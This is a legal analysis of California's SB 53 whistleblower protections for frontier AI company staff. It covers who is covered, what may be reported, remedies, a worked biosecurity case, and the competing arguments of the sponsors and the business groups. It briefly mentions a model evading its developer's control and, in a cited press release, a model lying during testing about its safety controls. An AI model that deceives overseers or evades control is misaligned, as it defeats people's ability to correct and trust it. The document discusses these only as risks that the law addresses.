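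Most of S8828 follows SB 53 closely. The definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer have nearly the same wording, and both let members of the public report incidents, in California to the Office of Emergency Services. But SB 53 put its transparency rules in California's Business and Professions Code and its employee protections in the Labor Code, and New York adopted a version of the transparency rules without the employee protections. The rules on sharing information between agencies also reflect this omission. California's officials may pass on both incident reports and reports from covered employees, while the matching passage in S8828 mentions only incident reports and developers' risk assessments.

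Section 1424 of the new article preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A New York employee who faces retaliation for warning about a frontier model therefore has to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, and any federal protection that applies.

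## What California's law gives an employee, step by step

Two California statutes can protect an employee who reports a danger at an AI company. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protect a limited group of employees who report catastrophic risks, even if the company has broken no law. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 also gave AI companies new legal duties, so section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports a breach of them.

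According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law. A researcher in the London office of a San Francisco company would therefore probably have to seek protection under other laws.

The new sections also apply only to frontier developers, and it isn't always clear which companies qualify. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run, but companies seldom publish the total. In late January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. There may have been others, and employees are better placed than outsiders to know.

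### Who has protection

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but it does not list which jobs qualify. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. For most other jobs, the answer depends on how broadly a court reads "responsible for" and "addressing".

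Whether an employee is covered also depends on what counts as a critical safety incident, a term that SB 53 defines twice. In the transparency chapter, which governs what companies must report, a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition, which determines who is a covered employee, also includes thefts that result in damage to or loss of property. A security engineer who guards the weights therefore has a good claim to protection without having to connect a theft to death or injury.

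LawAI notes that if information security work counts, a substantial share of a company's staff could be covered employees. On a narrow reading, only the safety team would qualify, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally, and the California Supreme Court generally reads the Labor Code in favour of employees, as Justice Liu (2023) reaffirmed in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*. A company's lawyers would reply that an earlier draft protected every employee and that the legislature deliberately chose a smaller group. The broad reading seems more likely to succeed for security staff than for employees such as recruiters or salespeople.

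Employees who are not "covered employees" under SB 53 rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which applies regardless of an employee's job (Justia, *California Labor Code Section 1102.5*, 2024). The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. SB 53 confirms that these employees keep this right when they report breaches of SB 53 itself.

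Section 1102.5 is broader than the new sections in several respects. It protects people whom the employer merely suspects of having made a report or being about to make one, and people who refuse to take part in illegal activity. It also forbids employers to punish someone because a family member blew the whistle. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out relatives, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 do leave them out, but if one spouse reports a violation of law, section 1102.5 should protect the other.

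### What an employee may report

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition also covers a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

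The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so an attack that killed five people and seriously injured 46 would meet it. LawAI's summary gives the figure as fifty deaths, which makes the test sound harder to meet than it is. The legislature did not define "serious injury", so in an outbreak it may be unclear how sick a person has to be to count.

An employee can report a catastrophic risk before the company releases the model, because the definition includes risks from developing, storing or using it. The definition excludes risks from information the model provides if that information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving the model in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

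The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk also differs slightly from the transparency chapter's. It refers to "foundation models", which are general-purpose models of any size, while the transparency chapter refers to "frontier models", which exceed the computing threshold. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from one of a frontier developer's smaller models. But SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models, so misleading the public about the smaller model would not breach it.

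The meaning of "property" is also unclear. The transparency chapter defines it as both tangible and intangible property, while the Labor Code chapter doesn't define it. A judge might, but does not have to, borrow the transparency chapter's definition, which would help an employee who warns that a model could destroy valuable data. Both chapters exclude a fall in the value of shares.

Covered employees may also report any violation of the transparency chapter. A frontier developer breaks the law if it releases a new frontier model without publishing a transparency report, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

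Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. This duty is especially useful to employees because breaking the framework now violates a state statute, whereas before 2026 it would have broken only a voluntary promise. Suppose a company's framework promises strict access controls for any model that passes a certain biological test, and the company releases such a model without them. Every employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the statute can report it, even without knowing any biology.

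This is more useful when the framework is precise. If a company promises only to "consider appropriate mitigations", its staff have little to measure its conduct against.

### Who may receive the report

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may report to the attorney general or a federal authority. Within the company, the employee may report to a manager or anyone else with authority over them, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

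In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds several uncertainties in this list. She says the statute does not make clear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US attorney general. This should not matter much in practice, because the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway, and covered employees may use a hotline that California's attorney general runs. Luskin and LawAI also think it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", which is a bigger problem. An employee who wants to brief a senator would be safer going to an agency or the attorney general as well.

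Employees may not realize that section 1107.1 leaves out other state agencies. A biologist who discovers that a model can help make a pathogen might call the state's public health department. If the company has broken no law, section 1107.1 does not protect that call. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send it their incident reports. Section 1102.5 protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, but only if the employee reasonably believes there has been a violation.

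Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* gives the rules for the attorney general's hotline. The office refers each call to the appropriate authority and keeps the caller's identity confidential, but only during its initial review. LawAI's statement that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements is therefore too strong. The attorney general may later pass a covered employee's report to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The report remains exempt from public records requests.

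Inside the company, an employee may report to a manager who already knows about the problem. This was in doubt until the *Kolla's* case, in which a nightclub bartender complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The lower courts held that section 1102.5 did not protect her, and the Court of Appeal reasoned that she had told the owner nothing new. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a "disclosure" need not reveal anything unknown to the person who receives it. SB 53 also uses the verb "disclose", so an evaluator who repeats a warning to executives who have already read the test results should have protection.

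The evaluator might also face the objection that writing up bad results is part of the job. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". The legislature left those words out of section 1107.1, which is odd for a law that protects safety staff. A court would probably reject the objection anyway, since the section protects these employees precisely because their jobs involve assessing and managing risk.

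### Contracts, notices and the internal channel

A company may not sign or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from going to one of the listed recipients. Because the ban includes enforcement, it should also stop a company from relying on an agreement that a covered employee signed before 2026. The separate ban on contracts that block reports under section 1102.5 mentions only entering into them.

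Employees outside the covered group have less protection against contracts that block reports. Section 1102.5 prohibits a "rule, regulation, or policy" that does so, but does not mention contracts. It also has an exception that allows an employer to act against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. Section 1107.1 has no such exception. This difference could matter a great deal when the evidence of danger is an unpublished test result or part of the model's design. A covered employee can give that evidence to the attorney general with some confidence, while a colleague who reports a violation with the same document might have to argue about whether it contains a trade secret.

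These rules would still have let OpenAI ask people to promise never to criticise it, as long as the promise left covered employees free to approach the listed recipients. A company can still prohibit someone from publishing a critical essay, unless another law forbids the restriction. Employees on government projects may have even fewer rights, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

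Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. A company can do this by keeping a notice on display in its workplaces, giving new covered employees equivalent notice and periodically sending it to remote staff. Alternatively, it can send a written notice every year and make sure each covered employee acknowledges it. Unlike a notice on display, an annual notice sent only to covered employees gives each recipient evidence that the company regarded them as covered.

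Large frontier developers must also provide the anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and give quarterly reports to officers and directors, as the March 2025 draft had proposed. To provide the monthly updates, a developer needs a way to exchange messages with the employee without learning who they are. The quarterly reports should make it hard for a middle manager to keep a warning about a model from officers and directors for long.

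LawAI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who honestly reports a vague suspicion has used the channel as the legislature intended, but may have no claim if the company works out who they are and fires them. LawAI adds that a company may be able to identify people easily if it limits the channel to a small group, and that the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to do so.

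The law also does not specify who should run the channel. A company might hire an outside firm to take the calls, but disclosures to such a firm are not themselves protected, because it is neither a manager nor a covered employee. The quarterly reports probably solve this, since they bring the disclosure to officers with authority over the employee. An employee who suffered retaliation before the first quarterly report would find it harder to argue that the disclosure was protected.

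Employees who are not covered have no guaranteed access to the channel. LawAI argues that if the company lets them use it to report a violation, section 1102.5 should protect them, because those who receive the reports have authority to investigate.

### What an employee can win

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover attorney's fees and ask for a temporary court order while the case is pending. The enacted law kept these remedies from the March 2025 draft. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The order might put a dismissed evaluator back in their job long before a trial, although the company could still discipline them for unrelated conduct.

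The rules on proof are probably the most valuable part of the remedy. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Kruger (2022) explained how nearly identical rules work under section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson stocked a paint company's products in hardware stores. He said his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours, so that the stores would have to discount it and the company would avoid buying it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics hotline and refused to take part. The company eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him. It later fired Lawson after he failed to meet the goals in a performance plan.

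A federal trial court ruled for the company because Lawson had not shown that its stated reason, his poor performance, was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Employees have to show only that their whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the punishment, even if legitimate reasons also contributed. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the whistleblowing.

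An AI evaluator whose performance reviews suddenly get worse after giving a warning would be in a position similar to Lawson's. The company could produce evidence of missed deadlines, but it would have to convince the court that it would have dismissed the evaluator for those alone.

It is less clear whether a covered employee can claim damages, and law firms summarised the law differently within weeks of its signing. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) told employers that covered employees could sue for damages for any harm suffered. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentioned only a lawsuit for court orders, in addition to any remedies under existing law. Luskin pointed out that the legislature had not listed back pay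 or compensatory damages, which whistleblower laws usually list.

The difficulty arises because SB 53 put its employee protections in a new chapter of the Labor Code, chapter 5.1. Justia's *California Labor Code Section 1105* (2023) preserves employees' claims to damages for violations of "this chapter", which is chapter 5 and includes section 1102.5. The Supreme Court cited section 1105 in *Lawson* when it said that employees could sue privately for damages. An employee who reports a violation of law can avoid the problem by using section 1102.5, but that option isn't open to one who reports only a lawful danger.

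That employee could still argue for damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under all other state laws, and Luskin notes that California courts already let people sue when an employer fires them for reasons that offend public policy. A lawyer could argue that firing someone for a disclosure protected by section 1107.1 offends public policy. Luskin is unsure whether the clause preserving other remedies covers claims based on judges' past decisions, but another part of SB 53 provides more generally that it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. Damages therefore seem likely, but an employee would have to litigate the point.

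The $10,000 civil penalty has a similar limit. It comes from section 1102.5 and applies to violations of "this section", although LawAI treats it as the penalty for retaliation under SB 53. It goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation, but a covered employee punished for reporting a danger that breaks no law would probably not receive it, since section 1107.1 contains no penalty of its own. Retaliation is also not among the transparency failures for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer. But if a company promises in its published framework not to retaliate against staff, punishing a whistleblower might count as a failure to comply with the framework, which can lead to the larger penalty.

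Employees can also go to the state's Labor Commissioner, either instead of going to court or before doing so. Under the procedure in Justia's *California Labor Code Section 98.7* (2024), they have one year to complain, and the commissioner can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages with interest. But the procedure applies only to laws within the commissioner's jurisdiction. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, dated June 2026, lists section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. The list may be out of date, because section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings and to the commissioner's citations. An employee relying only on section 1107.1 would be unwise to delay while checking whether the commissioner has jurisdiction.

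An employee who signed an arbitration agreement may not get a public trial, because these agreements send disputes to a private arbitrator. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits them. Another California law forbids employers to require them as a condition of employment, but the department reports that a court order prevents the commissioner from enforcing this ban against agreements covered by the Federal Arbitration Act.

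### A worked case

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco tests a new model and concludes that the model could guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen. The company's staff estimate that a plausible attack would kill or seriously injure about 60 people. The company plans to release the model with a filter that the testers found easy to bypass. Its framework sets no rule against this, and it has said nothing false in public, so nobody can identify a law it has broken.

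Four people learn of the results and separately warn the attorney general. The company fires those it employs, ends the contractor's contract and bars the former employee from its next share sale. The table shows the likely result for each person, including if the estimate falls to 40 or if the company makes a false public statement.

| Person | 60 casualties, no law broken | 40 casualties, no law broken | 60 casualties, false public statement |
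|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity evaluator | Protected by section 1107.1 | Depends on what the 40 means | Protected by both sections |
| Product engineer | Probably unprotected | Unprotected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | Unprotected, unless really an employee | Unprotected | Protected by section 1102.5 if a staffing agency supplied them |
| Former employee | Uncertain, probably unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain, probably unprotected |

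The evaluator's job is to assess this kind of risk, and help with a biological weapon is one of the listed routes to catastrophe. It doesn't matter that a human would carry out the attack, because the condition about human oversight applies only to cyberattacks and other crimes. The company's best argument is probably that the model's instructions are already available in textbooks and scientific papers. The evaluator could reply that the model also corrects a novice's mistakes as they happen, which a textbook cannot do. Even if a court later sided with the company, the evaluator would only need to have had reasonable cause to believe otherwise. But with no violation to report, the evaluator would probably not get the $10,000 penalty and would have to seek damages instead.

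**The engineer.** A product engineer who works on the chat window and sees the results in a shared document probably has no responsibility for critical safety incidents. An engineer who built the weak filter has a much better claim, since the filter addresses the risk. An engineer without that connection has to find a violation, and the company's framework is the obvious place to look. If it promises to keep such a model behind stronger safeguards, the planned release would be a reportable breach once it happened.

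**The contractor.** SB 53 protects employees. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. A worker supplied by a staffing agency may also be able to use section 1102.5 when there is a violation, because it treats a "client employer" that uses such workers as an employer. A self-employed tester with several clients has neither argument, but could try the public portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which takes confidential reports of critical safety incidents. However, no incident has happened yet, and using the portal would not stop the company from ending the contract.

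Suppose the employee was a biosecurity evaluator who resigned two months before contacting the attorney general. Section 1107.1 refers to "an employee", without mentioning former ones. California's law on warehouse quotas gives some rights to "current or former" employees, so the company could argue that the legislature would have mentioned former employees in section 1107.1 if it had meant to cover them. Someone who made the report before resigning would have a stronger case, even if the company excluded them from the share sale afterwards. Section 1102.5 also prevents a new employer from punishing someone for reporting a violation at their previous job, but it does not clearly protect a person who first reports after leaving and whose old employer still controls their shares.

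The threshold is awkward to apply when the estimate changes from 60 casualties to 40, because the result depends on whether 40 is a maximum or an average. If 40 is the most people the attack could plausibly harm, and property damage could not exceed $1 billion, the risk is not catastrophic and section 1107.1 does not protect even the evaluator. But 40 may be an average over many possible outcomes. If an attack has a one-in-ten chance of harming 400 people and otherwise harms nobody, the average is 40, but a 10% chance of 400 casualties is surely a material risk of harming more than 50. An average of 60 could also fail the test if it came from a disaster so improbable that a court did not consider the risk foreseeable or material. An evaluator should therefore report the chance of harming more than 50 people as well as the average.

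Suppose the estimate is again 60 and the company announces that its tests found no meaningful help for novices. That is a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The engineer, who had almost no protection before, can report the statement under section 1102.5. But if the attack could harm at most 40 people, the company could argue that its statement did not concern a catastrophic risk. The engineer would then need another violation to report, such as a false statement about compliance with the framework or a breach of consumer law.

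Neither section would protect any of the four for giving the results to a journalist, however grave the danger and even if the company had lied. If the evaluator went to the attorney general and then to a newspaper, the report to the attorney general would still be protected. If the company fired the evaluator and said the leak was the reason, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without the report to the attorney general. It might well succeed if it had a strict confidentiality policy and a record of firing other people who leaked.

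## The sponsors' case that employees can check what companies report

SB 53 depends mostly on what AI companies publish about themselves. Wiener and the bill's three sponsors, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, argued that protecting employees would help to keep those publications honest. They took much of their reasoning from Newsom's expert group. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill, but listed whistleblower protections among the "key instruments to increase transparency". Put together, the case runs as follows:

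1. AI companies know far more about their models than the state does.
2. A transparency law relies on what those companies choose to say.
3. When a published statement is false, employees are often the only people who can tell.
4. Protecting employees who speak up therefore makes the other duties enforceable, at little cost to the public.

### What the state cannot see

In the spring of 2025, the sponsors and their allies wrote to legislators that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know if a product seriously endangered the public. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted the letter and agreed. They thought most government bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate these models without help from insiders.

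Newsom's experts looked for precedents in other industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how a Stanford engineer, John Laurmann, warned an energy industry task force that climate change could halt world economic growth, but some industry leaders kept dismissing such forecasts. The experts concluded that when companies study the effects of their own technology, "a significant information asymmetry can develop" between insiders and the public. Wiener copied that sentence into the findings at the start of SB 53's July 2025 text, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted.

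The energy case shows that an industry can know about a danger long before the public does. It is weaker evidence that legal protection would have led to disclosure, since nobody can say whether the people who knew about the danger would have used such a law.

For AI, the experts relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing how they reduced those risks. A law can raise those scores by requiring companies to publish more. But the index measures disclosure, so a company could score well with an untrue report.

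### Why a published report needs a witness

Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and its own summary of the risks of each new model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September 2025 that large developers also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

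Outside researchers may catch some false claims by testing a released model. But they can't test a model the company hasn't released, or find a bad result the company left out of a summary. An employee may know about such models and results, and may know whether a redaction hides a trade secret or merely something embarrassing.

*What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives an example of an incident that companies would have to report. During routine testing, a developer catches a model lying about how well its safety controls are working, and the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If the developer kept quiet, the state would have little chance of finding out unless someone who had seen the test came forward.

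Employees can also supply evidence of what the company knew. If an outside researcher proved that a published claim was wrong, the company could still invoke SB 53's good-faith exception by saying it had made an honest mistake. An employee who had sent executives contrary results a week before publication could make that defence much harder.

This is why LawAI calls protection for employees who report breaches "a critical oversight mechanism". The protection might also prevent some breaches, since an executive tempted to leave out a bad result would have to worry that anyone who had seen it could report the omission. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur quoted in a July press release by Encode AI (2025), said that reporting requirements and whistleblower protections would "deter egregious practices without interfering with innovation".

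The sponsors had a reasonable argument that relying on employees to check company reports would be cheap. California would not have to place inspectors in every company, because potential witnesses already work there. The sponsors added in their spring letter that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so the bill would turn an emerging industry norm into law. The public would still have to pay for someone to investigate employees' reports and take companies to court.

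### What employees cannot check

Employees can expose a company that hides what it knows, but they help much less when the company is unaware of a risk. Newsom's experts made a similar point about transparency in general, and wanted outside researchers to look for risks that developers had missed. They called their approach "trust but verify", in which protections for whistleblowers and outside researchers support the verification.

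The experts had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as instruments for increasing transparency. The findings in the July text of SB 53 described whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency", but omitted third-party evaluations. The Assembly committee tried to fill the gap by adding independent audits from 2030. Its staff compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". Wiener removed the audits in September, which made employees more important as a check but left them with work that the experts had wanted outsiders to share.

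In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the experts' draft, Bullock and Arnold (2025) pointed out a second difficulty: section 1102.5 would probably make a special rule for AI employees who report violations of law redundant, unless the rule added something new. The same applies to reports of false safety claims, since SB 53 made those claims illegal.

The argument that employees can check what companies publish supports the transparency duties and employee protection in general better than it supports the new Labor Code sections. Those sections do help employees check, because they require an anonymous reporting channel and prohibit contracts that block reports. But the better reason for them is probably that some dangerous conduct is legal, a gap the sponsors stressed in their spring letter, before the bill had any transparency duties.

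### What Newsom's experts recommended

The experts' advice on whistleblowers is little more than a page long. They used the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 to set out the choices a legislature would face, and left most of them open.

| Question | The experts' position | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who should have protection? | Open. Adding contractors may improve accountability but costs more | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
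| What may they report? | Legislators "may consider" covering more than violations of law | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the transparency rules |
| Who should receive reports? | Open. Possibilities include the company's board or a designated government body | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues |
| How should the state enforce the rules? | Deliberately not discussed | Lawsuits by employees |
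| What about nondisclosure agreements? | Deliberately not discussed | Companies may not use contracts to block protected reports |

The extra cost of covering contractors, in the experts' view, would come from additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. They did not estimate it.

Two later accounts made the group's advice sound more definite than it was, and the final text supports neither. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, in the San Francisco Public Press, reported that the group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. AIWI read the group as wanting to protect only a few people. Secure AI Project and its allies came closer to the text in July, when they told the Assembly committee that the experts had recommended stronger protections and suggested covering a broader range of conduct.

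The experts gave a breach of a company's own safety policy as an example of such conduct. Bullock and Arnold had warned about similar wording in the draft. They wrote that if employees were protected only when a company broke its own policy, companies would have a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 avoids this problem for reports of danger, which it protects even when the company has broken no policy. But a company can still leave employees fewer breaches to report by writing a vaguer framework.

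Bullock and Arnold suggested that the experts recommend protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as federal law does. The experts did not adopt the phrase, but Wiener put nearly the same words into SB 53 in September. The change narrowed the bill, though two advocates of whistleblower protection had proposed the standard.

The legislative record contains less from former AI company staff than the "right to warn" letter might suggest. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, registered support for SB 53, but neither Assembly analysis includes a statement from it. Lessig, who had represented the letter's signatories, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, reviewed the experts' draft, though this does not mean they endorsed the result.

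### What Anthropic endorsed

Anthropic announced its support for the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener narrowed the employee protections. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic's announcement (2025) described the protections as covering "specific and substantial dangers", which is the September wording, so the company was endorsing the narrower version.

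Anthropic listed the employee protections as one of five things SB 53 would achieve. Its main argument was that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with rivals. The bill would make disclosure compulsory for all these companies. This is a good argument for the transparency rules, but Anthropic did not explain how employees would help to enforce them.

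The company also named three things it hoped policymakers would improve, none of which concerned employees: the computing threshold, the amount of detail that developers must publish about their tests, and regulators' ability to update the rules. The endorsement is good evidence that a large developer found the September provision acceptable. It provides little evidence of whether Anthropic thought the provision important or would have opposed a broader one.

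### Whether anyone would report, and who would act

The sponsors' case depends on an employee who is willing to report and an official who can act on the information, and a statute can't guarantee either.

At the Senate hearing where Saunders testified in September 2024, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, described a would-be whistleblower as "you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers. The right to sue helps with only part of this problem, because an employee may also worry about finding another job or about their own shares losing value if the report damages the company.

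The sponsors acknowledged that employees might be afraid to approach their supervisors. Their answer was the anonymous internal channel, which they hoped would resolve problems "without the government needing to get involved". Employees would turn to the authorities if the channel failed. This seems sensible when senior managers haven't heard about a problem, but it is much less helpful when they approved the false statement themselves.

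The deterrent could work even if most employees would stay silent. Suppose 20 employees know that a published claim is false, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 64%. With five such employees, it is about 23%. Colleagues influence one another, so the true chance could be a good deal lower, but the example shows why it matters how many people feel safe enough to report.

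Bullock and Arnold were more worried about what would happen after a disclosure. They told the experts that there would probably be no clear chain of command for processing it, sharing it securely and acting on it. They proposed a dedicated government hotline or office with its own procedures, which would also give companies some assurance about their trade secrets. In their final text, the experts ask for a clear reporting process but do not recommend a hotline or office. AIWI noted that they had also proposed no deadlines for responding to reports.

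SB 53 relies on the attorney general's existing hotline. In the letters the committees reprinted, the sponsors did not explain who would assess a technical warning. They could have argued that a false statement is fairly easy to investigate, because an official can compare the published claim with the internal test result. Assessing an employee's warning that a model is dangerous, when the company has said nothing false, would require much more expertise.

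### Why the sponsors accepted less

Wiener and the sponsors seem to have given no detailed public explanation at the time for narrowing the employee protections. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener called SB 53 a balanced, "light touch" bill at the 11 September hearing. His office's press release after the bill passed said the bill protected "employees" and did not mention the new limit on which employees qualified.

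Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, gave the fullest explanation after Newsom had signed the law. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly against their companies. He said Encode had wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them through disputes "in public or in private".

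Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is reasonable but doesn't fit the provision very well. No draft of SB 53 protected leaks to the press, and the July version kept employees' reports out of public records, so secrets would have gone to officials rather than directly to competitors. Narrowing the protected group does reduce the investigations and lawsuits a company might face, which was perhaps the more realistic concern.

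Wiener defended the protections that remained, telling the Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about a safety practice that might be legal. He called it "a very bold new step". Such protection was new for California's AI companies, but federal employees and railroad workers already had it, and Bullock and Arnold had also pointed to an Illinois statute.

The sponsors' original argument makes the compromise easier to defend. Employees who test models for catastrophic risks kept their protection, and any employee can still report a false safety claim under section 1102.5. The compromise probably weakened the checking of companies' claims most by dropping protection for outside testers, who depend less on a single company than its own staff do and can find risks the company has missed.

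## The employers' case that general employment law is enough

Business groups told California's legislators that ordinary employment law already protected AI employees who report wrongdoing, and that a special law would add confusion and invite abuse.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made most of this case in joint letters with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two technology trade groups. They opposed SB 53 "unless amended". The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed it outright. So did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the group's opposition without its reasons.

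None of these groups appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis from April 2025, when the bill contained little besides the employee protections and the public computing cluster. They objected after Wiener added the transparency duties in July, and they wrote mostly about those duties. CalChamber's July letter runs about six pages in the committee's reprint, with two paragraphs on whistleblowers. That suggests the groups didn't object strongly to the employee section alone, though they may also have been slow to notice it.

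### Whether AI needs its own rule

Of the letters the committee reprinted, only CalChamber's September letter objected to having a separate employee section. CalChamber complained that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". It argued that existing laws protect employees who report violations, and that because these laws are tied to illegal acts, everyone knows which reports are protected.

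The drawback of that clarity is that employees are unprotected when their company is doing something dangerous that no law forbids. The sponsors had stressed this gap in the spring, contrasting AI with older industries, where a safety hazard usually breaks some regulation and ordinary law protects whoever reports it.

CalChamber cited two laws to show that there was no gap in protection, but neither fills the gap. Labor Code section 6310 protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, but an evaluator who fears that a model will help someone release a pathogen in another city is not reporting a working condition. CalChamber also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". The Act's main whistleblower section protects people who report fraud at publicly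 traded companies. The wording about danger comes from the whistleblower law for federal employees.

The objection is stronger against the part of SB 53 that protects employees who report violations of transparency rules, because section 1102.5 would have covered those reports anyway. Even there, SB 53 adds a ban on contracts that block reports, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

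CalChamber also warned that a separate standard for one sector would set a poor precedent. But many industries already have their own whistleblower rules. The San Francisco Public Press pointed to federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and to a California law that protects health care workers and patients who report unsafe conditions, even if those conditions are legal. CalChamber could fairly reply that each extra statute makes it harder for employees to work out which one protects them, and SB 53 is a good example of this.

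### Objections to the drafting

The other objections were to how Wiener had drafted the section. He addressed several of them and could have addressed the rest without removing the section.

CalChamber complained in July that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was too broad. The definition covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and it counted a model's ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which plenty of ordinary software can do. The Chamber of Progress feared that whistleblowers and regulators would each interpret the definition differently. Companies might then be investigated over what a model could enable, before it had done any harm.

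The Chamber of Progress letter quoted the phrase "materially likely", which the July definition did not contain, and criticized a $100 million computing threshold that Wiener had already replaced. Requiring demonstrated harm, as the letter preferred, would also defeat the law's purpose, since a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the casualty and damage thresholds were high enough to capture "only the most dire situations".

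In September Wiener narrowed the definition, giving CalChamber much of what it had requested. CalChamber then objected that the terms in the new phrase "specific and substantial danger" were inherently subjective. Yet in the same passage it had cited nearly identical words from the existing law it considered adequate.

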